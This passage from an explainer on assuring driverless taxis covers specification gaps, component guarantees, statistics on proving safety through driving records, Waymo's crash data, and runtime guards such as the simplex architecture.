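So far it has been clear what counts as a mistake, but for the whole taxi it often isn't. Burton and McDermid define the semantic gap as the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. The gap arises when the intentions are more varied than what the designers wrote down. For example, "Give way to pedestrians" leaves it unclear what the taxi should do when a man is chatting at the kerb with his back to the road, or when a woman waves it on.

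They trace the gap to three causes: an unpredictable environment, an unpredictable system with many interactions, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. The third is easy to underestimate. A human driver who is told to give way knows how to do it from a lifetime of dealing with people, so nobody had to write down the details. The taxi's designers have to write them down or hope that the training data contain them.

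*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an automated car drives along a row of parked vehicles and cannot see a pedestrian who is about to step out between two of them. The car's safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users, but the specification doesn't mention hidden areas that may contain people.

A better detector would not help here. A taxi that takes half a second to react and then brakes hard needs roughly 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If the pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead, the taxi hits her even if the detector finds her in the very first frame. To stop in time, the taxi would already have to be driving at about 35 km/h in case someone was hidden from view. The car would still be dangerous on this street even if its detector scored 100% on every test of visible pedestrians.

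Engineers can repair the omission once they notice it. In the case Nolte and colleagues describe, engineers add hidden areas to the car's model of the world, define a new competence ("responding to occluded vulnerable road users") and require training images with labelled hidden areas. But someone first had to think of parked cars, and no test of the detector would have prompted that thought.

### From a risk target to a recall figure

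One could try to avoid the problem by starting with a tolerable level of risk for the taxi and calculating what the detector must achieve. Suppose the city accepts one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million hours of driving. The taxi passes 100 pedestrians an hour, and one in 1,000 steps into its path. That makes one dangerous encounter every ten hours, so the taxi can fail in at most one in a million of these encounters.

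Now suppose that the taxi fails only when the detector misses all ten frames. If the misses are independent, a recall of 75% is enough, because 0.25 to the tenth power is about one in a million. If the detector misses the same people in every frame, it needs a recall of 99.9999%. The same risk target can therefore require either figure, depending on how the misses are distributed, which recall doesn't measure. The calculation also took the number of pedestrians and their habits as known, and left out the taxi's speed, its other sensors and how badly each collision would injure someone.

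Nolte and colleagues report that researchers have not yet settled on effective safety metrics for a whole automated vehicle, and that it remains difficult to break such metrics down into pass-or-fail criteria for tests. ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI safety, assumes that someone has already analysed the whole vehicle's hazards and written the requirements. It requires engineers to trace these requirements down to the AI but gives no specific method for doing so. Nolte and colleagues suggest using competences, such as responding to hidden pedestrians, as a middle layer, since each one combines a required behaviour with a standard of performance. The approach seems sensible, but they present it as a starting point that needs further research and validation.

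### When guarantees do combine

Engineers do sometimes derive a result for the whole from results for the parts. One way is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they write down for each part what it promises and what must be true for the promise to hold. They then check that other parts meet each of these conditions. For an emergency stop, an invented set of promises might look like this:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
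|---|---|---|
| Detector | The pedestrian is visible, within 40 metres, and similar to people in the training data | It reports her within 0.3 seconds |
| Planner | It receives a report of every such pedestrian, and the taxi is driving at 50 km/h or less | It sends a braking command within 0.1 seconds |
| Brakes | They receive the command, and the road is dry | They act within 0.1 seconds and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second |

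The delays add up to half a second, during which the taxi travels 7 metres, and braking takes another 14 metres. A taxi that comes within 40 metres of a visible pedestrian therefore stops with about 19 metres to spare. We can establish this without testing every combination of parts.

The method also works when the guarantees hold only with some probability. If each of the three parts violates its guarantee in at most one encounter in 10,000, the chain fails in at most three in 10,000, whether or not the failures coincide. Engineers can also handle loops, such as a planner that sets the speed on which the detector's performance depends, by showing that each part will meet its guarantee at the next instant as long as all of them have met theirs so far. After one violation, that proof no longer applies and errors can compound.

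The other parts of the taxi meet some of the assumptions in the table. The planner relies on the detector's report, and the brakes rely on the planner's command. But no part of the taxi can make the road dry or make pedestrians resemble the training data. A warehouse owner could meet such conditions by fencing off the area, keeping the lighting constant and giving everyone the same orange vest, but nobody can guarantee them in an open environment.

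Engineers know what to measure to check that a road is dry, but "similar to people in the training data" is much harder to define. The National Academies explain that safety here depends on a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should get an output between their labels. This is inherently difficult for some learning algorithms, and nobody can list in advance all the ways a new input might differ from the training data. In one robot that had learned to grasp objects, the success rate dropped drastically when the scene or the shape of the gripper changed, so fitting a new gripper broke an assumption that was not in any contract.

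Adding a novelty detector to the table would only move the gap to another row, because it relies on a similar untestable assumption.

This explains why composition has worked so well for older machines. According to Rueß, current safety engineering practice is restricted to deterministic systems in well-defined settings, usually with a human operator as the last resort, as with an aircraft's autopilot. In such settings engineers can state the assumptions and somebody can enforce them. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, they argue that autonomy doesn't subvert existing safety processes but that engineers must supplement them. The two positions are compatible, because the reasoning in the table remains valid on a city street even though engineers there lack evidence for some of the entries in its middle column.

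### Describing how hard a system is to assess

Some systems depend on such assumptions far more than others. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) offers a scheme for describing the differences. An assessor rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions and plots the ratings on a spider chart.

| Dimension | Level 0 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Engineers have written all requirements as rules | Engineers have mostly stated high-level objectives |
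| Adaptiveness | Works only where nothing is uncertain or changes | Prepares for many foreseen changes, reacts to unforeseen ones and learns from them |
| Breadth of functionality | One type of task | Many types of task, with variants |
| Depth of functionality | One routine step | Many very complex steps |
| Environmental diversity | Nothing else is present | No limit to the kinds of things present or their interactions |
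| Environmental dynamism | Little or no change | At least two of the frequency, speed and size of changes are high |
| Independence from intervention | Needs a person's continuous input | Needs no human input in any intended setting |
| Independence from oversight | People monitor it continuously | People review it only after an accident or incident |

The usual alternative is a single scale of autonomy levels, such as the one on which the taxi counts as Level 4. A driverless shuttle on a fenced track could reasonably be Level 4 too. On the eight dimensions, the two might get the same rating for independence from intervention, but the shuttle would rate perhaps 1 for environmental diversity and the taxi 4 or 5. That difference matters for assurance because the track's owner can enforce assumptions about the environment that the taxi company cannot. Similarly, a high rating for underspecification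 suggests a wide semantic gap.

Combinations of ratings can be more informative than single ones. One person who tried the scheme said it could reveal when a rigidly specified system was about to be used in a very dynamic environment. Porter and colleagues add that even expert users probably can't check in real time whether a system with great depth of functionality is working correctly, so a safety argument that relies on their supervision is weak.

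The scheme describes a system but doesn't measure how much evidence an assessor will need. Of the 16 people who evaluated it, 15 thought it could be useful in their work, but nobody has compared its ratings with how hard the systems actually are to assess. Its environmental dimensions cover only what the system can perceive. A taxi without microphones might get a lower rating for diversity because it cannot hear sirens, even though the missing microphones give an assessor more cause for concern.

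### How much of the difficulty comes from AI?

The case of the parked cars depended very little on machine learning. Nolte and colleagues, who work at a German university and at companies including Mercedes-Benz and Deutsche Bahn, argue more broadly that researchers, standards bodies and regulators separate "AI-related" assurance problems too sharply from all the others. Engineers traditionally break requirements down step by step and then test back up from the parts to the whole, a procedure they draw as a V. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee". Nolte and colleagues reply that an open environment breaks it too, whatever technology the car uses, because developers cannot foresee every situation.

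They do list problems specific to AI. A large network is a black box with up to trillions of interacting parameters, a slight change in its input can change its output significantly, and its engineers have to argue that their datasets are sufficient. But deciding what the car may encounter and how it should behave comes first, and a car with hand-written software needs that work just as much.

The position paper uses an invented case, so it offers an argument but no measurements. One way to test the argument is to imagine replacing the taxi's trained detector with hand-written rules. The taxi would still miss the same people repeatedly, since a rule that looks for legs fails every time on someone in a long robe. The taxi's errors would still change its next input. The specification would still omit the hidden pedestrian, and it would still be impossible to derive a recall figure from the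 risk target.

If the detector used hand-written rules, engineers could find the weakness by reading them. They could see the rule about legs, realise whom it excludes and write "assumes visible legs" in the table of promises. A trained network has assumptions too, but nobody wrote them and nobody can list them by inspecting its parameters. That is a serious difference, and Nolte and colleagues would probably agree, since they name the black box as a problem specific to AI. Being unable to read the assumptions makes the guarantees of the parts harder to state, but it doesn't explain the rest of the problem. A company that went back to hand-written rules would get a detector that its engineers could read but that would most likely perform worse, and the taxi would still drive past the parked cars at 50 km/h.

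## How much testing or operation would show that the whole system is safe?

Because results for the parts can't simply be combined into a result for the whole taxi, a company might instead drive the assembled taxi and count collisions. The count includes the effects of interactions among the detector, planner and brakes, so nobody has to model them. But serious collisions are rare, so a short test will probably contain none, whether the taxi is excellent or mediocre.

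### What a clean record proves

Suppose the taxis have driven n kilometres without a collision. If collisions happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of having none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn reaches about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). A fleet with a rate of 3/n or higher would therefore have had at most a 5% chance of avoiding a collision, so the company can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. The same rule works for hours, journeys or any other unit of exposure.

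To show that they meet a target of at most one collision per 3.85 million km, the taxis need to drive about 11.5 million km without a collision. Three hundred taxis that each drive 300 km a day would cover that in a little over four months. If one collision occurs along the way, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the required distance rises to 18.3 million km. After a second collision, the multiplier is 6.30 and the distance is 24.2 million km.

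The taxis must also be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A fleet that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of completing 11.5 million km without a collision. For a 90% chance, the fleet would have to average about 110 million km per collision, 28 times the target.

For the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the rule requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand machines running day and night would need about 340 years.

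As in the detector test, the driving has to match real use and someone has to recognise every failure. The rule also holds only if the failure rate is constant, so the taxis, their software and the city must stay much the same throughout.

### The classic arguments against relying on tests

Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that directly testing software whose failure can kill people would take far too long. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the faults engineers have already found and fixed, also need too much testing. If successive failures come after 10, 100 and 1,000 hours of running, such a model might predict the next one after 10,000. To predict a billion hours between failures, an engineer must either test for almost that long or extrapolate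 far beyond the data. Running redundant versions of the software doesn't solve the problem either, because no experiment can confirm that they fail independently at such low rates.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar position in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they said the immediate reason for the earlier paper was requirements of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

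Suppose an assessor starts with no information about a system's failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After n hours without a failure, the Bayesian probability that the system will run another m hours without one is n/(n+m). A machine that has run 10,000 hours without a failure therefore has a 99.9% chance of running another 10 hours without one, but only a 50% chance of running another 10,000. To be 95% sure of a further million hours without a failure, the assessor needs 19 million failure-free hours.

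An assessor who has good reasons to trust a design can start with more confidence in the system, which is how aircraft makers avoid having to show safety by testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that claims of less than one failure in a billion demands have always required near-complete understanding of how the machine works, with testing as one part of the evidence. They consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning, because developers shape a trained model's behaviour by experiment and cannot follow its internal workings in detail. The National Academies conclude that engineers have to rely on testing because formal proof scales poorly.

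These arguments concern what people can know before a machine enters service. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, called a sound demonstration of very high dependability impossible "before operation of the software". The limit is less severe for a driverless taxi, because the safety standard set by human drivers is much lower than the standard for airliners. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US fatal crash rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 mph, that is about one fatal crash every three million hours, or about 300 times the aviation target.

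Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of calculation to driverless cars in 2016. By the 3/n rule, a company would need between 214 million and 273 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no worse than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars that averaged 25 mph around the clock would take 10 to 12 years to drive that far. A commercial fleet of thousands could do it in a year or two, but its passengers and everyone else on the road would be part of the test.

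### Why an update weakens the evidence

Suppose the company retrains the pedestrian detector after the taxis complete their 11.5 million km. The clean record applies only to the old software, so on a strict reading n returns to zero. A company with 300 taxis that updates its software every six weeks would drive 3.8 million km between updates and never reach 11.5 million km with any one version.

Engineers can try to reuse some of the evidence from the old version by arguing that the new version is at least as good. Suppose they are 90% sure of this. The new version might still miss the target because the old version did well only by luck (a 5% doubt) or because the update made things worse (10%). Adding the two doubts leaves at least 85% confidence that the new version meets the target. More driving with the old software would reduce the 5% but not the 10%.

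The conclusion then depends on how engineers justify the 90%. With hand-written software, they can often trace which functions a change affects, but retraining a network can alter its output on any image, including images the old version handled well. Engineers can replay recorded drives through both versions and compare the outputs, but this is an open-loop test, with the limits described earlier.

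### Ways to need less driving

All the methods for shortening the test replace some of the missing collisions with an assumption.

The first possibility is to learn from near misses, which are far more common than collisions. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods, extrapolates from the worst events in a record to worse ones that haven't happened yet. Suppose that in 10 million km the taxis come within one second of hitting something 1,000 times, within three-quarters of a second 100 times, within half a second 10 times and within a quarter of a second once. The count falls by a factor of ten with each quarter-second step. If that pattern continues, a gap of zero, which is a collision, should happen 0.1 times in 10 million km, or once in 100 million km. Real analyses use the same reasoning but fit a curve to all the near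 misses instead of using four counts.

The extrapolation assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. That may be true when the taxi brakes a little late. But a taxi that never detects a man in a long robe doesn't brake at all, and the record of late braking can't be used to estimate how often that happens. The last step of the pattern also rests on a single event, and there could easily have been none or three.

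Scenario-based testing starts from a list of situations, such as a child running out or a car jumping a red light. Testers stage each one on a track or in a simulator, measure how often the taxi crashes, multiply by how often the situation occurs per kilometre, and add up the results. The sum omits every situation that isn't on the list. Suppose an unlisted situation occurs once per million km and the taxi crashes half the time. That alone causes a collision every 2 million km, so the taxi misses the target of one per 3.85 million km even if it passes every listed test.

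A short test before deployment can show an outside assessor that a system is bad, but it can't establish that a good system is good enough. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. They found previously unknown unsafe scenarios, and the system had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for. It crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate, so it would have only a 5% chance of driving 1,000 miles without a crash.

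Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in a simulator than on the road, then corrects the results for the difference. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one of every 1,000 real encounters. If the simulator makes this happen in every second encounter, 500 times as often, the tester counts each resulting collision as 1/500 of a collision. If 10,000 simulated encounters produce 50 collisions, the estimate is 50/500 divided by 10,000, or one collision in 100,000 real encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million encounters to produce 50 collisions. Feng and colleagues developed this approach for driverless cars in 2023 by training simulated road users to behave dangerously at the moments that matter most.

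The correction relies on knowing how often real pedestrians step out. If the assumed rate is once in 1,000 encounters but the true rate is once in 200, the estimate is five times too low. Simulated pedestrians must also step out in the ways that real ones do, and the simulated camera must fail in the conditions where the real camera fails. Running a million simulations can make the statistical error tiny, but it doesn't reduce errors caused by a wrong rate or an unrealistic simulation.

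### Do simulated results transfer to the road?

The National Academies note that engineers often have to use simulation because real data on rare dangerous events are hard to collect. The same lack of data makes it hard to check how accurately the simulator represents those events.

Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the data site of the Google-owned driverless taxi company, describes a study that reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because not speeding or driving drunk would be enough to avoid starting many of these crashes. The study also covers only crashes that humans had, so it leaves out any that only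 a driverless car would cause.

A direct check of a simulator's accuracy would compare the crash rate a company predicted from simulation before a release with the rate on the road afterwards. Waymo's site gives the measured rates without predictions alongside them. It describes the road data as a way to validate, after deployment, the company's process for deciding that a release is ready. A low crash rate on the road is some evidence that this process works overall, but an outsider can't determine from it how accurate the simulator was.

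### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is about 437 million km, or 38 times the distance in the example above. Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and compares them with police records of crashes by human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

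The next table gives approximate counts worked out from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals come from applying a standard Poisson calculation to those counts and treating the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected for human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
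| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

Chance alone cannot explain differences this large. The pedestrian figures are the closest thing to an overall assessment of the taxi in this example. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had about 93. These figures cover the sensors, planner, brakes and speed together in real traffic, and calculating them doesn't require knowing the detector's recall.

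The newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers fewer miles, 56.7 million, and uses benchmarks for the same vehicle types, road types and locations. Waymo reports that the paper found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. These reductions are close to those in the newer data. However, Kusano works for Waymo, and the paper uses the company's own method.

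IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an outside check from July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. Its researchers took the reports that driverless car companies filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 22% of 736 crashes as reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is therefore 68% lower, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76% by the same Poisson calculation. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

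### How much depends on the human benchmark?

Raw crash counts mean little without a comparable figure for human drivers. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), but the fleet was also driving much further. Of the 186 crashes reported by early October 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped.

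The same newspaper reports that Waymo's rate fell from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall may be due to a change in reporting rules. IIHS explains that until the rules changed in 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot.

Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, so Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would drop from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate, compared with 82% lower with the correction. The 32% is a national average, and the true figure may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably makes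 human drivers look safer than they are.

Whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles matters even more. A crash between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company's data contain every crash that any of its cars was in, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make a driverless fleet's crash rate look about 1.7 times as high as it really is relative to that of human drivers.

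Crash rates also vary widely by location. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so the company weights human crash rates by where its cars drive. It lacks suitable data to adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

Critics also object to comparing the cars with average drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) considers human driving far too low a bar. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, as well as old cars with few safety features. An insurance study by Swiss Re, with Waymo, addressed the problem of old cars. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models. Nobody has an equally good benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles they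 drive.

Other companies' records are much harder to judge. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but can't produce crash rates. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that the best driverless technology has fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can yet make this claim for the whole industry. Sceptics quoted in the same article add that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents. Waymo replies that it must report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, and that the regulator can investigate any inconsistency.

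### Where 271 million miles are too few

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Human drivers at the national average would have had three or four fatal crashes in 271 million miles. The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, and apparently none was the Waymo's fault. One happened in Dallas in August 2026, after Waymo's data ends. Another killed a motorcyclist in Arizona in 2025. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) dates the third to January 2025, when a Tesla driver caused a pile-up in San Francisco that involved an empty Waymo.

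Waymo's two fatal crashes in 271 million miles are compatible with a true rate between about 0.09 and 2.7 per 100 million miles. The national rate for human drivers, 1.1 to 1.4, lies inside that range, so we can't tell from this record whether Waymo's cars are involved in more or fewer deaths than human drivers. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate includes motorways and country roads. If Waymo's true rate were half the human one, the company would need about 960 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Waymo had reported about 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, so it drove roughly 51 million in the following three months. At that pace, it would reach 960 million in a little over three years.

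The deaths also illustrate the problem with updates. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. A large fleet can partly make up for this. If a new release drove 51 million miles without a serious injury, the 3/n rule would put its serious-injury rate below 0.06 per million miles, well under the human benchmark of 0.21. But the same clean record would only put its death rate below about 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than four times the human rate.

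### What an average leaves out

A company can measure the average injury rate of a whole driverless taxi service without anyone having to understand the neural networks, provided that the service drives enough miles in a fairly stable setting and the company publishes the data. The result describes past driving in particular places, and it becomes available only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

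The average can hide large differences between kinds of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Small samples can also mislead. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin, where it had driven relatively little, was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's later and larger record there has 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The two studies count different kinds of crash, so the difference between them doesn't measure an improvement, but the IIHS result would have been a poor basis for judging whether Waymo was safer than human drivers in Austin.

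New conditions are a harder problem. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, so the 271 million miles driven there provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. The failure rate can also rise when a rare kind of input becomes common, as in the earlier example with three cells. The National Academies describe this happening to medical imaging systems that are trained on data from a university hospital's patients and then used in a hospital with a very different mix of patients. Matthew Raifman of UC Berkeley, who compiles California's crash data, told the Los Angeles Times that driverless cars are probably quite a bit safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today".

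Mileage is also the wrong unit for events that affect the whole fleet at once, such as a faulty update or a network failure that stops every taxi. A thousand taxis driving for one ordinary day provide a thousand days of evidence about individual collisions, but only one day of evidence about fleet-wide failures. Adding taxis increases only the evidence about collisions. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Even if no fleet-wide failure had happened in the roughly 2,200 days since then, the 3/n rule would show only that such failures occur less than about once every two years.

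## Can the design make the whole dependable when the AI part is not trusted?

A company that relies on a crash record has to put its taxis on the road first. It could also design the taxi so that a mistake by the pedestrian detector rarely leads to a crash. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend treating learned components as untrusted black boxes and checking or guarding them from outside while they run.

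Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can strongly assure the AI component, because nobody understands its inner workings well enough. Engineers may still be able to assure the taxi if a simpler part, which they do understand, stops the detector's mistakes from causing harm. This reverses the claim that engineers can assess an AI component but not the system around it. The argument works best for one machine with a known list of hazards, so it doesn't settle the question for a fleet in a city.

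### Safe AI or safe use of AI?

In *Safe AI vs Safe Use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) distinguish making an AI safe from using it safely. They argue that an AI can control a dangerous system without being safe itself. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that must stay within a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position and a conventional guidance system can take over at the boundary, so the drone stays inside however badly its AI flies.

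Engineers can make a system dependable by avoiding faults, tolerating them, or recovering after a failure. They don't understand trained networks well enough to avoid faults in them, and recovery is too late if the taxi has already hit a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely mainly on tolerance, so the taxi has to detect an error and correct it before it causes a failure.

They call the opposing view the trustworthiness perspective. Its supporters expect careful engineering, such as the AMLAS method described earlier, to justify some confidence in the model itself. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, similarly call for a rigorous design discipline that reduces uncertainty about AI to acceptable levels. Supporters can also point out that a guard doesn't make the taxi more capable. If the detector is poor, the guard will stop the taxi every few minutes and passengers won't use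 it. Better perception could let the taxi detect hazards earlier and avoid them more gently.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches have merit, and place systems on a spectrum according to how much the safety argument relies on the learned parts. They object that advocates of the trustworthiness approach often misjudge how much confidence a given harm requires. They associate weak assurance with failure rates of about one in 1,000 and strong assurance with one in a billion, and see no way to close that gap by improving the model. Their short 2025 position paper contains no measurements, so its case is based on this reasoning and the record of older industries.

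Guarding is also possible only if someone can define a bad output. This is easy for the language model that takes passengers' requests, because conventional software can reject everything except a new destination inside the ring road. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it is hard to specify a correct output, let alone check for one, when a general-purpose model does research or writes letters.

### The simplex architecture

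The usual pattern for a guard is the simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that decides which one is in charge. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers originally wanted it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating software while a machine runs. This makes it attractive for a taxi whose detector changes every few weeks, because an argument for the guard that doesn't depend on the detector still holds after the detector is retrained.

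Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) gives another reason to use such an architecture in aviation. Engineers normally trace each piece of an aircraft's code back to a requirement, which helps them find functions that nobody intended. They can't do this with a neural network, so Collins Aerospace accepts that the network may contain unintended functions and designs the architecture to keep them from affecting safety.

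The monitor needs a safe set, a set of situations from which the simple controller can always prevent harm. Rueß and Burton write the condition for emergency braking as EB(S) ⊆ S. If the car brakes in any situation in the set S, it must stay in S.

Suppose a taxi is approaching a stationary van at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and its planner has not detected the van. The monitor measures the gap by radar ten times a second. At each check, it assumes the worst case, in which the planner accelerates the taxi by 3 metres per second every second until the next check. The brakes then take 0.2 seconds to engage and slow the taxi by 7 metres per second every second. In this worst case, the taxi travels 1.4 metres before the next check, 2.8 metres while the brakes engage and 14.4 metres while braking, a total of 18.6 metres. The planner may therefore keep control as long as the gap is at least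 18.6 metres.

At one check, the gap is 19.0 metres and the planner stays in control. A tenth of a second later the gap is 17.6 metres, so the monitor switches to the simple controller, which brakes. The taxi needs 16.6 metres to stop, which leaves a metre to spare. The calculation is the same whether the planner missed the van because of fog, a bad update or a hacker. Once the taxi is safe and stable again, the monitor can return control to the planner, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

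The guarantee depends on the brakes and the road. On a wet road where the taxi can slow by only 4 metres per second every second, the same guard would switch at the same point and the taxi would hit the van at about 31 km/h. Engineers could assume that the road is always wet, but the monitor would then have to intervene at 29 metres, and on dry days it would keep braking for vans that the planner was about to drive around. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this trade-off by calculating the safe region for the current conditions and choosing among several verified controllers. Its architecture kept the system safe under deliberately injected faults, and when the main controller was a network trained to copy another driver. But a taxi using this method has to determine the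 conditions correctly, including whether the road is wet.

A guard also can't help if the taxi is already outside the safe set when the hazard appears, as with the pedestrian described earlier who steps out from between parked cars. To protect her, engineers would have to allow for hidden people when they define the safe set.

The best-known system of this kind in service is the automatic ground collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014. It compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the system levels the wings, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. The untrusted controller here is a pilot who has blacked out or become disoriented, but the system would work the same way if a neural network were flying. Ancel et al. (2024) describe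 flight tests that apply the same principle to drones for use in cities, with safety software that runs independently of the unassured autopilot.

### What if the guard has to see?

A stored map is enough to avoid the ground, because the ground doesn't move. The main objection to guarding a taxi is that no map shows where pedestrians are. A guard that has to find people in images needs its own learned detector, which has the same weaknesses as the one it is guarding.

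Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem and compare eight architectures. The table covers five of them.

| Design | If the main detector misses a pedestrian | Assurance, according to Bloomfield and Rushby |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception and planning only | Nothing intervenes | None |
| A guard that checks the planned path against the main system's own picture of the street | She is missing from the picture, so the guard approves the path | The guard's code can be verified, but not the result |
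| Two different learned perception systems that contribute to one picture, with a guard | The guard works if the other perception system finds her | Weak |
| A conventional emergency brake with its own simple sensor | The taxi brakes hard if the sensor registers her | Strong, but only for the hazards it covers |
| The last two combined | The taxi usually slows early, with the emergency brake in reserve | Strong for the same hazards, with fewer emergency stops |

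The strong entries depend on a guard that doesn't use AI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, consider it feasible to assure a simple radar-based brake for a narrow task, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But such a brake can trigger when there is no danger, or brake hard when slowing a little earlier would have been enough, and a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. It also covers only some hazards. One US study sorted human drivers' crashes into 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association found that current emergency brakes help somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

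Bloomfield and Rushby's solution borrows from nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, another intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down as a last resort. Suppose the taxi's main software classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect only an unidentified obstacle and stop the car abruptly. A learned safety system between the two could change lanes earlier as a precaution. Engineers have to prove only that this middle layer makes emergency stops rare enough to tolerate, not that it makes the taxi safe. Fewer stops make the ride more pleasant, but the strong assurance still doesn't cover hazards that the simple brake can't detect.

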